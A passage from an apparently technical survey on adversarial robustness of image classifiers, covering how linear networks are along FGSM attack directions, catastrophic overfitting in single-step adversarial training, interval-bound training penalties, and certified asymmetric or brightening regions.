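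The tests of DeepZ and ZonoDual start from boxes, and the segments of Mirman and colleagues connect latent vectors. Koller and colleagues use attack directions only in training, where they build some input zonotopes from several attacks. The centre of these zonotopes is x plus the average perturbation, and each generator is one perturbation divided by the number of attacks. With a single FGSM perturbation δ, the centre is x + δ and the generator is δ, so the segment runs from x to x + 2δ, twice as far as the attack goes. A centre of x + δ/2 and a generator of δ/2 would give the attack segment, from x to x + δ.

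On a small MNIST network, training on these attack-based zonotopes led to certificates covering the full ball for 94.0% of test images, slightly more than the 93.8% certified when training used the full ball. The smaller zonotopes also start with fewer generators, so training takes less computation.

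## Measurements of trained networks along attack directions

How much a trained network bends along the attack segment affects both how well one gradient predicts the margin at the FGSM endpoint and how many linear pieces an exact method has to handle. Goodfellow and colleagues devised FGSM because they believed networks bend very little. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested that belief in 2019 by counting linear pieces, and later work has measured local linearity in much larger networks.

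### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are nearly linear, whereas early speculation had blamed extreme nonlinearity. Linear models with many inputs are vulnerable because many tiny input changes can add up to a large change in the output. Engineers choose ReLUs and similar units because nearly linear networks are easier to train, so these networks should have the same weakness.

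"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes adversarial examples to the linearity of neural networks. Its main evidence was that FGSM, an attack designed for linear models, also worked on neural networks. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM gave an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%, on a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several affine functions. The paper also traced the ten class scores of one handwritten 4 along the FGSM line. The scores were "conspicuously piecewise linear", and the network kept misclassifying the image over long stretches of the line.

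Another test used adversarial examples made for a maxout network. When a linear classifier also misclassified one of them, it chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which responds to distance from a stored point, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data.

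Taken literally, the explanation predicts a constant gradient and no breakpoints between an image and its FGSM version. A looser reading allows breakpoints but requires the gradient to stay nearly constant, so that the tangent plane at the original image remains accurate. Goodfellow and colleagues almost certainly did not mean the literal reading, since their plot had visible kinks.

### Counting pieces

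Sotoudeh and Thakur took images that the network classified differently after an FGSM perturbation and ran ExactLine on the segment from each image to its perturbed version. They divided the number of linear pieces by the segment's length to get a density, then did the same for a random perturbation of equal size. The networks classified MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs and were trained normally, with PGD or with DiffAI, a certified training method that minimises a bound on the loss over a region around each training image.

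For one CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird, a normally trained network had 212.60 pieces per unit of length in the FGSM direction and 129.46 in a random direction. If lengths are straight-line distances between images with pixels from 0 to 1, a segment with ε = 0.03 is 1.66 units long and would have about 350 pieces in the FGSM direction.

The next table gives the density in the FGSM direction divided by the density in a random direction. Each entry is a median, with the middle half of the ratios in brackets.

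| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.36 (0.99–1.76) | 1.78 (1.60–2.02) |
| DiffAI | 0.98 (0.92–1.38) | 1.67 (1.47–2.03) |
| PGD | 1.22 (0.97–1.51) | 1.84 (1.65–2.10) |

On CIFAR-10, the FGSM direction was clearly denser for all three kinds of training. The MNIST result was weaker. About a quarter or more of the ratios in every row were below 1, and so was the median for DiffAI.

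Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that the literal assumption was stronger than the explanation needed, so they also compared the gradient at x with the gradient on every other piece of the segment, weighting each piece by its length. The mean error exceeded 250%. They concluded that the tangent plane is a poor approximation and that their results falsify the fundamental assumption of the linear explanation.

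### Many pieces can still follow a straight trend

The breakpoint counts refute the literal version, since a single breakpoint disproves it. They are much weaker evidence against the looser version, because they don't measure how sharply the function bends at each breakpoint.

A margin can start at 0.9 and have 100 pieces of equal length, with slopes alternating between −1.1 and −0.9. It then ends at −0.1 and stays within 0.001 of a straight line. The tangent at x predicts a fall of 1.1, and the true fall is 1. Example B has only two pieces on its attack segment, but its tangent predicts a margin of −1 at the endpoint, where the true margin is 0.6.

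A three-point test distinguishes these cases. *SORA* (2026) describes one, ELLE, that is used as a training penalty. It takes two random points near an image and a third on the line between them, then compares the loss at the third point with the value obtained by linear interpolation between the other two. The same comparison for the margin, using the two ends of the attack segment and a point between them, gives a gap of at most 0.001 for the 100-piece function and 1.28 for example B at t = 0.8.

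The test included only images on which FGSM changed the network's answer, which also limits the inference. In each case one gradient had found a damaging direction, even though the network's slope changed many times along the segment. The test therefore can't show how often the gradient gives a poor direction. The network may have curved even more along segments where FGSM failed, in which case the selection favoured the linear explanation.

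Linearity along these segments would not have established the explanation either. Sotoudeh and Thakur call it necessary but not sufficient. In Example A, for instance, the margin is exactly linear on the attack segment but drops to −3.5 elsewhere in the ball.

The networks were also small. The experiment code, 95616ARG's *SyReNN*, loads its image networks from ERAN, a public repository of verification tools and test networks. Modern image classifiers are far larger, and many use smooth activations, which have no linear pieces to count.

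### What a gradient error of 250% measures

The error figure is stronger evidence than the piece counts because it reflects how much the gradient changes. It shows that the gradient at x poorly predicts the full gradient further along the attack direction, including which pixels matter most. An attack that recomputes its gradient halfway may therefore change direction, which is one reason PGD can succeed where FGSM fails.

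However, the margin along the segment depends only on the gradient's component in the direction s, not on the full gradient. Suppose the entries of a CIFAR-10 network's gradient follow a bell curve, and the gradient then changes by 250% of its length in a random direction. The slope along the segment typically changes by only about 6%, because a random vector in 3,072 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction. The margin could therefore fall almost as predicted despite the large gradient error.

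Such an error could also build up from small changes. Xiao Zhang and Dongrui Wu found in 2020 that the gradient changes little between neighbouring linear regions. If each of 300 breakpoints changed the gradient by 15% of its original length, in unrelated directions, the total change would be about 260% of that length (15% × √300).

The figure is also a mean over images, so a few extreme cases can dominate it. For example, nine images with errors of 20% and one with an error of 2,320% would average 250%. Images with a tiny gradient at x are likely to produce such extremes, because the error is measured relative to that gradient.

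A more direct test would compare the predicted and actual margins along the whole segment. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) makes a similar comparison between the correct class's score and its linear approximation along the FGSM direction, out to twice the smallest step that causes an error. ExactLine could make the same comparison without sampling.

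### How far the tangent holds in modern networks

*How Local Is Local Enough?*, published in November 2026, replaces the 2019 test as a guide to current image models. It studies encoders, the parts of a network that turn an image into a list of features. A final linear layer can then compute class scores from those features. The paper compares the true change in the features after a step in a given direction with the change that the derivatives at x predict.

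The departure scale is the smallest step at which this prediction fails. With a tolerance of 10%, the prediction fails when the squared length of the true change is below 0.9 or above 1.11 times the predicted value, or when the cosine of the angle between the true and predicted changes is below 0.9. For random directions, both measures are averages over many directions.

Distances are measured in gray levels, where one gray level is a root-mean-square change of 1/255 per pixel value. An unclipped FGSM step with ε = 8/255 is eight gray levels long. Across seven trained encoders and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the median departure scale in random directions was between 0.05 and 0.31 gray levels. For comparison, rounding an image to 8 bits introduces an error of about 0.29 gray levels.

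The prediction failed at even smaller steps in the direction to which the features are most sensitive at x. For four of the seven encoders, the median departure scale in that direction was at or below 0.0066 gray levels, the smallest step tested. *Neural Expansion* (2026) found the same ordering in a small MNIST network, where the linear approximation held up to a distance of about 0.4 in sensitive directions and 1.2 in insensitive ones. Neither experiment used the FGSM direction, but both agree with the 2019 finding that networks are less linear in directions where small changes have the most effect.

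The closest measurement to an FGSM step involves ODIN, a method for detecting images unlike the training data. Like FGSM, ODIN takes one step along the sign of a gradient, but its step is meant to raise the probability of the predicted class. ODIN divides the scores by 1,000 before computing that probability, so the logarithm of the probability changes almost in proportion to the top score minus the average score.

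In four ImageNet classifiers, ODIN's step of 0.357 gray levels was longer than the departure scale for at least 93% of images. The log-probability still changed in the direction predicted from a single gradient for at least 97.8% of them, but the median change was only 31% to 64% of the predicted size.

*How Local Is Local Enough?* also tested DeepFool, which does attack the classifier. DeepFool steps to the nearest point at which the tangent planes predict a change of class, goes 2% further, and repeats from there if the classifier's output class has not changed. The first step would always succeed if the network were linear, but it succeeded for between 8.5% and 39.4% of images, depending on the classifier.

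Even so, the median change in the score difference after that step was 66% to 94% of the prediction, so the attack had usually covered most of the distance. DeepFool typically needed one step when the first step was within the departure scale, and three or four when it was more than ten times that scale.

These results help explain how FGSM can succeed even when its tangent plane is badly wrong. DeepFool's first step had a median length of 0.06 to 0.13 gray levels. FGSM with ε = 8/255 moves the image at least 60 times as far, so it can succeed even if it loses much of the predicted effect. But ODIN's step covers less than 5% of FGSM's distance, and the network may behave differently further along, so the margin could still recover before the endpoint, as in example B.

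### Nearby boundaries in many directions

Goodfellow and colleagues also claimed that adversarial examples occupy broad regions rather than isolated pockets. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues tested this in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), using two residual networks and 100 CIFAR-10 images. For each image, they searched for the nearest misclassified point, then for the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also sampled random mixtures of these directions and located the decision boundary along each.

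The distance to the boundary grew slowly with each added direction, and most mixtures of these directions reached the boundary at a distance not much greater than the directions themselves did. This supports the claim about broad regions. It also shows that certifying one segment can rule out only a small share of the nearby adversarial examples, since an image may have dozens of perpendicular directions in which the boundary is almost as close.

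Paiton and colleagues also found that the boundary's curvature was notably larger within the adversarial directions than within random ones, and that adversarial training flattened the boundary. However, the margin can be nonlinear even where the boundary is flat. In example B, the boundary is two parallel straight lines, and the margin reverses direction between them.

### Fewer pieces after robust training

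Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared normally trained networks with robustly trained ones. The table gives the median ratio of the density of pieces in the normal network to that in the robust one, with the middle half of the ratios in brackets.

| Robust training and direction | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DiffAI, FGSM | 3.05 (2.05–4.11) | 3.37 (2.77–4.94) |
| DiffAI, random | 2.50 (1.67–3.00) | 3.43 (2.78–4.42) |
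| PGD, FGSM | 0.88 (0.66–1.14) | 1.48 (1.22–1.67) |
| PGD, random | 0.80 (0.62–1.00) | 1.51 (1.21–1.80) |

Their summary that robust networks have up to five times fewer pieces matches the top of the range for DiffAI on CIFAR-10, where the typical ratio was a little over 3. PGD training reduced the number of pieces less on CIFAR-10 and increased it on MNIST, typically by 14% to 25% relative to the normal network. The ratios are similar in FGSM and random directions, so DiffAI seems to have reduced the number of pieces generally rather than just along the attack.

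DiffAI may do this because its bounds tend to loosen when many neurons can switch on or off within the region, so training favours neurons that stay in one state. This also reduces the computation needed for certification, because ExactLine has about a third as many pieces to process.

*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes a related finding from earlier work, that a sudden drop in the number of linear regions late in training coincided with better adversarial robustness. Neither result establishes the direction of causation. Sotoudeh and Thakur left open whether fewer pieces make a network robust, robustness reduces the number of pieces, or something else causes both.

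The 2026 measurements do not support a general rule that adversarial training makes networks more linear. In ResNet-50 networks trained against ℓ2 attacks of increasing size, the median departure scale in random directions stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 gray levels. Training against ℓ∞ attacks had a less consistent effect:

| Network | No adversarial training | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
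|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.13 | – | – | 0.42 | – |
| ViT-S/16 | 0.23 | – | – | 0.77 | – |

Every value is below one gray level, although the networks trained against changes of one to eight gray levels per pixel.

Adversarial training did reduce the slope. Over the range of ℓ2 attacks, the squared length of the predicted feature change fell by a factor of about 1,700, so its length fell by a factor of about 41. This may explain why the departure scales are short even though Qin and colleagues found much smaller linearity gaps after training against several PGD steps. The departure scale depends on relative error, while the linearity gap γ is an absolute error. If a network's predicted change shrinks from 10 to 0.2 and its true change from 5 to 0.1, the relative error stays the same and the absolute error falls from 5 to 0.1.

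### Linearity and vulnerability

Some researchers still treat vulnerability to FGSM as a sign of linearity. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), a study of altering images so that networks learn little from them, measures a network's linearity by the accuracy it loses under FGSM. By that measure, a DiffAI network that resists FGSM would count as less linear than a normally trained one, even though it has about a third as many linear pieces.

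*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) lists the linear explanation as one of several and cites objections that Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin raised in 2016. They argued that linearity is not enough to explain adversarial examples, and proposed that the decision boundary is tilted so that it passes close to the data along directions where the data vary little. A linear classifier can also have such a boundary, so a high piece count does not favour their account over the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues.

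A classifier's steepness matters separately from its linearity. Classifiers with weights (0.1, 0.1) and (10, 10) are both linear, but at ε = 0.1, FGSM lowers the margin of the first by 0.02 and of the second by 2.

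## Experiments on networks trained with single-step attacks

Adversarial training replaces each training image with an attacked version, which the network learns to classify correctly. The attack has to run again for every batch because the weights keep changing. Each PGD step takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, and so does the weight update. Training with ten-step PGD therefore needs 22 passes per batch, while single-step FGSM needs four.

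Single-step training takes less computation but risks catastrophic overfitting, in which PGD accuracy collapses partway through training while FGSM accuracy stays high or even rises. This is the clearest case of FGSM accuracy diverging from true robustness, because FGSM and PGD accuracy can differ by 95 percentage points on the same network.

### How the collapse unfolds

Kim and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using FGSM with a random start at ε = 8/255. Training ran for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. Averaged over three runs, the final networks correctly classified 84.5% of clean test images, 95.1% of images attacked with FGSM and 0.1% of images attacked with 50-step PGD.

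When Kim and colleagues attacked only the images that the network already classified correctly, accuracy was 84.4%. The other 10.7 points came from images that the network got wrong until FGSM altered them. FGSM can raise accuracy in this way because it computes its gradient from the correct label. The perturbation can therefore carry information about that label, and the network can learn to use it.

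Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse in finer detail. With plain FGSM training, accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. Pan repeated the training, saving the weights every 25 batches, and found that the fall took about 75 batches, or a fifth of an epoch. Over one 100-batch stretch, PGD accuracy dropped from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The images with the smallest margins before the collapse tended to lose robustness first.

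Warning signs appear shortly beforehand. Pan measured the cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and PGD, which is 1 when they match and 0 when they are perpendicular. It fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy dropped. *SORA* proposes a signal that needs less computation, the similarity between the gradients before and after the attack step, both of which training already computes. In one run, this similarity began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged. A weak multi-step attack cannot replace these signals. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% as accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed.

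Pan also investigated why training doesn't restore the lost robustness. FGSM training often keeps a running average of the weights, and this average stayed robust throughout the collapse. Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones and recomputed the training attack at each point. The training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while PGD accuracy fell by between 69% and 77% of its starting value. Minimising the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back towards the robust average.

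### Errors before the endpoint

FGSM training penalises errors only at the FGSM endpoint, so the network can make errors earlier on the segment without raising the loss, as example B shows. Kim and colleagues tracked distortion throughout training. Distortion is the share of images for which both ends of the segment are classified correctly but some point between them is not.

In a run with random starts, distortion appeared in epoch 22, when accuracy under seven-step PGD also fell. The network recovered between epochs 45 and 72, then collapsed permanently. Networks trained with two-step PGD or TRADES had no distortion at any stage.

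*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) measured where on the path these errors lie. After the collapse, accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full FGSM step and rose from there. Similarly, the accuracy of a collapsed network in *SORA*, trained at ε = 8/255, dropped sharply at a step of 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) also found these distorted intervals in networks trained with FGSM.

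### What an exact segment check would catch and miss

An exact segment check would find every such interval, however short. It would also reject images that inflate the FGSM score because the network gets them wrong at x but right at the endpoint. But because the errors cluster around a fifth of the way along the path, sampling a few points is enough to reveal that a network has collapsed. An exact check matters more for deciding whether a particular image is safe.

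But the check would miss part of the collapse. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli resumed FGSM training just before the collapse and tested the network batch by batch. Between batches 140 and 392, about 1.3 epochs, PGD accuracy fell to zero, while FGSM accuracy rose at every step length they tested and ended up almost the same at each. The errors at short step lengths appeared only after batch 392. Someone monitoring segment robustness would probably have seen it improve while the network was losing its resistance to PGD.

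This order of events also weakens the suggestion by Kim and colleagues that distortion along the segment causes the collapse. Another experiment by Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli weakens it too. They trained a network on a single step of DeepFool, an attack that chooses its own step length. PGD accuracy declined from epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65, but longer steps along the attack direction still did more damage than shorter ones. DeepFool had stopped working because its steps had become too short. On this network, checking the whole segment would add little to testing its endpoint.

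The attack segment also excludes steps against the FGSM direction. In *SORA*'s collapsed network, accuracy dropped sharply at a step of −6/255, although the tangent plane predicts that such a step should make the image easier to classify.

### Choosing the step length

Kim and colleagues turned their test into a training method. For each image x, the method computes one attack perturbation δ and classifies c evenly spaced points, from x + δ/c to x + δ. The network then trains on the first point it misclassifies, or on x + δ if it classifies them all correctly. If the network misclassifies x, it trains on x instead.

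Early in training the network misclassifies most images, so the perturbations start small and grow as it improves. To test whether this gradual growth alone prevents the collapse, Kim and colleagues ran ordinary fast adversarial training, giving every image the average perturbation size from the same epoch of their method. That network still collapsed, which suggests that fitting the step to each image matters.

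With c = 3, the method took 3.9 hours and reached 87.7% accuracy on clean test images and 33.9% under 50-step PGD. Training with seven-step PGD took 11.1 hours and reached 84.4% and 40.5%. The method's accuracy under seven-step PGD was nearly 100% on the training images, so its low test accuracy under attack reflects a failure to generalise rather than catastrophic overfitting.

Later comparisons were less favourable. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) found that the method of Kim and colleagues still collapses in some settings. Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty training methods in *FastAT Benchmark*, using the same networks, data and settings. On CIFAR-10, the method of Kim and colleagues scored 51.5% under 50-step PGD but only 38.3% under AutoAttack, a stronger ensemble of attacks by Croce and Hein, so PGD overestimated its robustness by at least 13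 points.

### Random starts and stronger noise

Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter identified catastrophic overfitting in 2020 and proposed RS-FGSM as a remedy. RS-FGSM starts from a random point in the ball, takes an FGSM step of size 1.25ε and projects the result back into the ball. In their experiments, it prevented catastrophic overfitting at moderate ε with almost no extra computation.

The protection depends on ε and on how training proceeds. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that on CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training collapsed above ε = 5/255, and RS-FGSM training with step size ε collapsed above ε = 8/255. Under their 200-epoch schedule, RS-FGSM training at ε = 8/255 collapsed with any step size larger than ε, including the recommended 1.25ε.

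Andriushchenko and Flammarion (*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, 2020) concluded that a random step does not prevent catastrophic overfitting. They argued that it helps mainly because it makes perturbations smaller. If the gradient signs are independent of the noise, an RS-FGSM perturbation has a root-mean-square size of about 0.89ε per pixel, compared with ε for plain FGSM.

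But N-FGSM, the method of de Jorge and colleagues, works with perturbations that are larger, because its noise usually reaches 2ε and it omits the projection. The same calculation gives their root-mean-square size as about 1.53ε. So smaller perturbations cannot fully explain why noise helps.

Projection weakens the attack when the noise is strong. Suppose the noise moves a pixel by +2ε and the gradient step then moves it by −ε. Clipping the total to the ball leaves the pixel at +ε, the same place as clipping the noise alone, so the gradient step has no effect. Without clipping, every pixel keeps its full gradient step. In 2021, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli had tried removing only the projection from RS-FGSM. Accuracy under 50-step PGD rose from 43.6% to 47.6% at ε = 8/255, and training stayed stable up to 11/255.

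N-FGSM matched or exceeded the robustness of the best earlier single-step method, GradAlign, with a third of the compute, but it can fail at larger radii. De Palma and colleagues used it to train a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs. Average AutoAttack accuracy was 37.8% at ε = 8/255, 7.1% at 16/255, where results varied widely between runs, and 0.2% at 24/255.

### Penalties on nonlinearity

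Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign directly rewards a nearly constant gradient. It adds a penalty that falls as the cosine similarity rises between the loss gradient at x and the loss gradient at a random point x + η in the ball. Because η can point in any direction, the penalty can detect nonlinearity away from the attack segment. In example A, the margin is linear along the segment, but in 9/32 of the ball the gradient points in a different direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.07 to the gradient at x.

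GradAlign prevented collapse at larger radii than RS-FGSM did, but it has to differentiate a gradient, which roughly triples the computation needed for training. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, Pan and Yao measured a training time of 35,944 seconds for GradAlign, more than the 28,575 seconds for PGD training.

ELLE, the three-point linearity test from the previous section, avoids computing the second derivative by comparing losses instead of gradients. Like GradAlign, it only samples points in the ball, so it doesn't prove that the linearity gap is small everywhere.

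In Pan and Yao's three CIFAR-10 runs, ELLE averaged 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would produce these figures. If one run did fail this way, the same arithmetic gives it about 37% accuracy under 50-step PGD, so PGD would have missed most of the failure.

### Interval bounds in the training loss

De Palma and colleagues used interval bound propagation (IBP) to control the network over the whole ball. The IBP loss is computed from interval bounds on the correct class's leads over the other classes. It is an upper bound on the worst loss in the ball, while the loss at an attacked point is a lower bound. The researchers had noticed that networks trained with more PGD steps had lower IBP losses, even though PGD training doesn't use IBP, so they tried reducing the IBP loss directly.

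Exp-IBP, a loss from earlier work on certified training, combines the two bounds:

L = (attack loss)^(1 − α) × (IBP loss)^α.

The combined loss equals the attack loss when α = 0 and the IBP loss when α = 1. Multiplying the losses helps in deep networks, where the IBP loss can be enormous. For example, if the attack loss is 2, the IBP loss is 2 × 10¹⁰ and α is 0.1, the combined loss is 20. When the IBP loss has fallen to 2,000, the combined loss is still about 4, twice the attack loss, so minimizing it still pushes the IBP loss down.

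A weighted sum, which De Palma and colleagues also tested under the name MTL-IBP, is harder to tune. For the sum to start at about 20 as well, the IBP loss would need a weight of roughly 10⁻⁹. Once the IBP loss had fallen to 2,000, it would contribute about 0.000002.

Computing the IBP loss takes about as long as two forward passes. The penalty that De Palma and colleagues designed, ForwAbs, needs only one. It gives every pixel an interval of width 2ε and multiplies the list of widths by the absolute values of each layer's weights in turn:

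width after layer k = |Wₖ| × width after layer k − 1.

The training loss is the attack loss plus λ times the sum of the final widths. ForwAbs ignores the ReLUs, which can only narrow the intervals, so its widths are never smaller than IBP's. For the two-input network from the first section, each input has width 1 on the unit square, so ForwAbs gives both neurons width 2 and the output width 4. IBP gives the output width 3, and the true width is 2. The ForwAbs widths depend only on the weights and ε, so they are the same for every image. An ordinary penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not reduce the IBP loss by a comparable amount.

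### Where interval penalties matched PGD training

The first experiments added these penalties to plain FGSM training of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs. Without a penalty, robustness to multi-step attacks fell to nearly zero about halfway through training at ε = 8/255, and by epoch 3 at 24/255. Exp-IBP, MTL-IBP and ForwAbs all prevented this collapse at both radii. At 8/255, Exp-IBP prevented it only with a very low IBP loss, which left the network less robust than the other two penalties did. At 24/255, Exp-IBP produced the most robust network.

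De Palma and colleagues then combined the penalties with N-FGSM and tuned them for ε = 24/255. At that radius, all three combinations beat training with five-step PGD and took less time, but they lost much robustness at 12/255. They did better relative to PGD training on smaller networks, and Exp-IBP matched ten-step PGD training at 24/255 on a five-layer convolutional network. Interval bounds get looser with depth. Before training, the 18-layer network's IBP loss was more than 10¹⁰ times that of the smaller networks.

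The next table gives AutoAttack accuracy in percent for the seven-layer network and 160-epoch schedule on which N-FGSM collapsed. The IBP row is for training on the IBP loss alone, without any attack.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.8 | 7.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.9 | 17.6 | 14.4 | 4.3 |
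| IBP | 29.4 | 21.7 | 16.7 | 3.8 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.3 | 18.2 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.1 | 21.1 | 15.1 | 6.2 |

Exp-IBP also beat five-step PGD training at all three CIFAR-10 radii. At 8/255, though, ten-step PGD gave the highest accuracy of any method.

The result for IBP at 24/255 is unusually secure because it comes with a certificate. IBP bounds certified 16.6% of the test images, so the network's true robust accuracy is between 16.6% and 16.7%. The network trained with ten-step PGD has a true robust accuracy of at most 15.1%, its AutoAttack accuracy. The IBP network is therefore provably more robust on these images, by at least 1.5 percentage points. Neither network is useful at this radius, however, since a classifier that gave every image the same label would have 10% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at any ε.

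ForwAbs prevented the collapse, although IBP bounds certified only 0.5% of the test set for its network at 24/255. Keeping the intervals moderately small can thus be enough to stabilise single-step training, even when they are too wide to certify more than a small fraction of images.

On CIFAR-100, none of these methods matched PGD training with any network or schedule that De Palma and colleagues used. ELLE was also significantly more robust than the interval methods at every radius on CIFAR-100, although they matched or beat it on CIFAR-10 from 20/255 upwards. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, N-FGSM did not collapse in the 18-layer network. ForwAbs improved the results slightly, while MTL-IBP caused a collapse at 12/255.

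### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods have nearly closed the gap to PGD training at ε = 8/255. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in percent from Pan and Yao's benchmark and from Pan's later paper, which used the same protocol. Training times are for CIFAR-10.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 | 16.62 | 14.87 | 33 |
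| Kim and colleagues | 38.33 | 18.83 | 11.94 | 35 |
| RS-FGSM | 43.09 | 21.42 | 16.33 | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 | 24.86 | 18.79 | 32 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 | 25.37 | 17.87 | 94 |
| ELLE | 32.46 | 21.21 | 18.81 | 49 |
| LIET (2025) | 49.99 | 26.64 | 19.88 | 43 |
| Pan (2026) | 50.45 | 27.15 | 20.47 | 63 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49 | 26.90 | 19.77 | 117 |

Plain FGSM scores well above zero here because the benchmark averages the weights during training and keeps the version with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images. PGD training without averaging reaches only 44.33% on CIFAR-10, but the averaged version is the fairer comparison because the single-step methods also use averaging.

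LIET removes information about the label during training. Pan's method trains on clean images and adds two penalties on the difference between the network's scores for clean and attacked images. After every epoch, it measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images. If that accuracy is more than eight points below its best value, the method replaces the current weights with their running average.

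Two of four CIFAR-10 runs without this reset collapsed to AutoAttack accuracies of about 7.5%, while none of the four runs with it did. Pan notes that four successes are still compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset cannot restore robustness in plain FGSM training, because the average eventually loses its robustness too. It was never needed on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, so the gains there come from the penalties. Pan tuned the penalty strengths separately for each dataset in small sweeps and reports the sweep results as AutoAttack accuracies, so selection may explain part of the narrow lead over PGD training.

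*SORA* also adapts the step length, but without testing extra points on the segment. Let v be the slope of the loss along the attack direction after the step, divided by the slope before it. If the slope changes at a constant rate over a step of length α₀, the loss peaks at a distance of α₀/(1 − v). With v = −1, for example, the peak is halfway along the step. *SORA* keeps a running average of v over the batches and uses this formula to set the maximum step for the next batch, up to a fixed limit. It then draws each pixel's step at random between zero and that maximum. This prevented catastrophic overfitting across several datasets and networks with the same settings, but Pan and Yao's benchmark doesn't include it.

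Two other 2026 papers show how much rankings depend on the test and the training settings. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), a single-step method called DDG used about a tenth of the computation of some multi-step methods and beat them under ten-step PGD. But two other single-step methods did slightly better than DDG under AutoAttack.

*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) replaces the usual training loss with an upper bound on it. On Tiny-ImageNet, this raised AutoAttack accuracy from 16.7% to 17.2% for N-FGSM and from 17.4% to 18.4% for ten-step PGD training, so PGD training stayed ahead. It lowered RS-FGSM's accuracy from 16.4% to 11.7%.

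Even a multi-step test during training can miss a failure. At the end of training in one of Pan's collapsed runs, accuracy under ten-step PGD on the held-out images was still 59% and the attack directions still agreed, but accuracy under 50-step PGD on the test set had fallen to 25.6%.

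## Other region shapes that have been certified

An attack segment leaves out many of the directions in which networks fail, while the full ball includes many noise patterns that no camera would produce. Researchers have certified several other shapes, some of which describe a change that happens to real images, such as brightening or rotation, and are the same for every network. Others are fitted to one network around one input, so their shape shows where that network is weak.

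### Boxes with unequal sides

Gehr and colleagues certified brightening, in which an attacker can make bright pixels brighter but cannot touch the rest. With a threshold δ, the region around an image x contains every image z such that

xᵢ ≤ zᵢ ≤ 1 if xᵢ ≥ 1 − δ, and zᵢ = xᵢ otherwise.

For x = (0.6, 0.85, 0.9) and δ = 0.2, the first pixel stays at 0.6, while the other two can brighten to any value up to 1. The region is a box with one generator per bright pixel, so a zonotope describes it exactly, although propagating it through the network still over-approximates. For one handwritten 8 and δ = 0.085, 84 of the 784 pixels can brighten. Each does so independently, so the region also includes images that brighten only in part, for instance around a shadow.

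On a convolutional MNIST network, analysis with zonotopes proved 80% of the properties at both δ = 0.025 and δ = 0.045, and analysis with intervals proved none, though each figure comes from only ten images. Gehr and colleagues also compared their method with the exact verifier Reluplex on a network with six layers of 200 neurons. Reluplex proved 3 of 60 properties with an hour for each, while their method, using sets of up to 64 zonotopes, proved 57 within a few minutes each. An FGSM step of any size normally falls outside the brightening region, because FGSM also changes the darker pixels.

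Li, Ji and colleagues, in *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*, gave every pixel two widths of its own:

xᵢ − aᵢ ≤ zᵢ ≤ xᵢ + bᵢ.

Their motivating example has a single input between 0 and 1 and a decision boundary at 0.5. A symmetric region around x = 0.3 can extend only from 0.1 to 0.5. An asymmetric region can extend from 0 to 0.5, because the predicted class stays the same below 0.1.

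The Amoeba program searches for the largest box that IBP can certify. It maximises the log of the box's volume, the sum of log(aᵢ + bᵢ), and penalises boxes that fail the IBP check. If the final box still fails, Amoeba shrinks all the widths by the same factor until it passes. The certificate relies on an over-approximation, so the true safe region may be larger.

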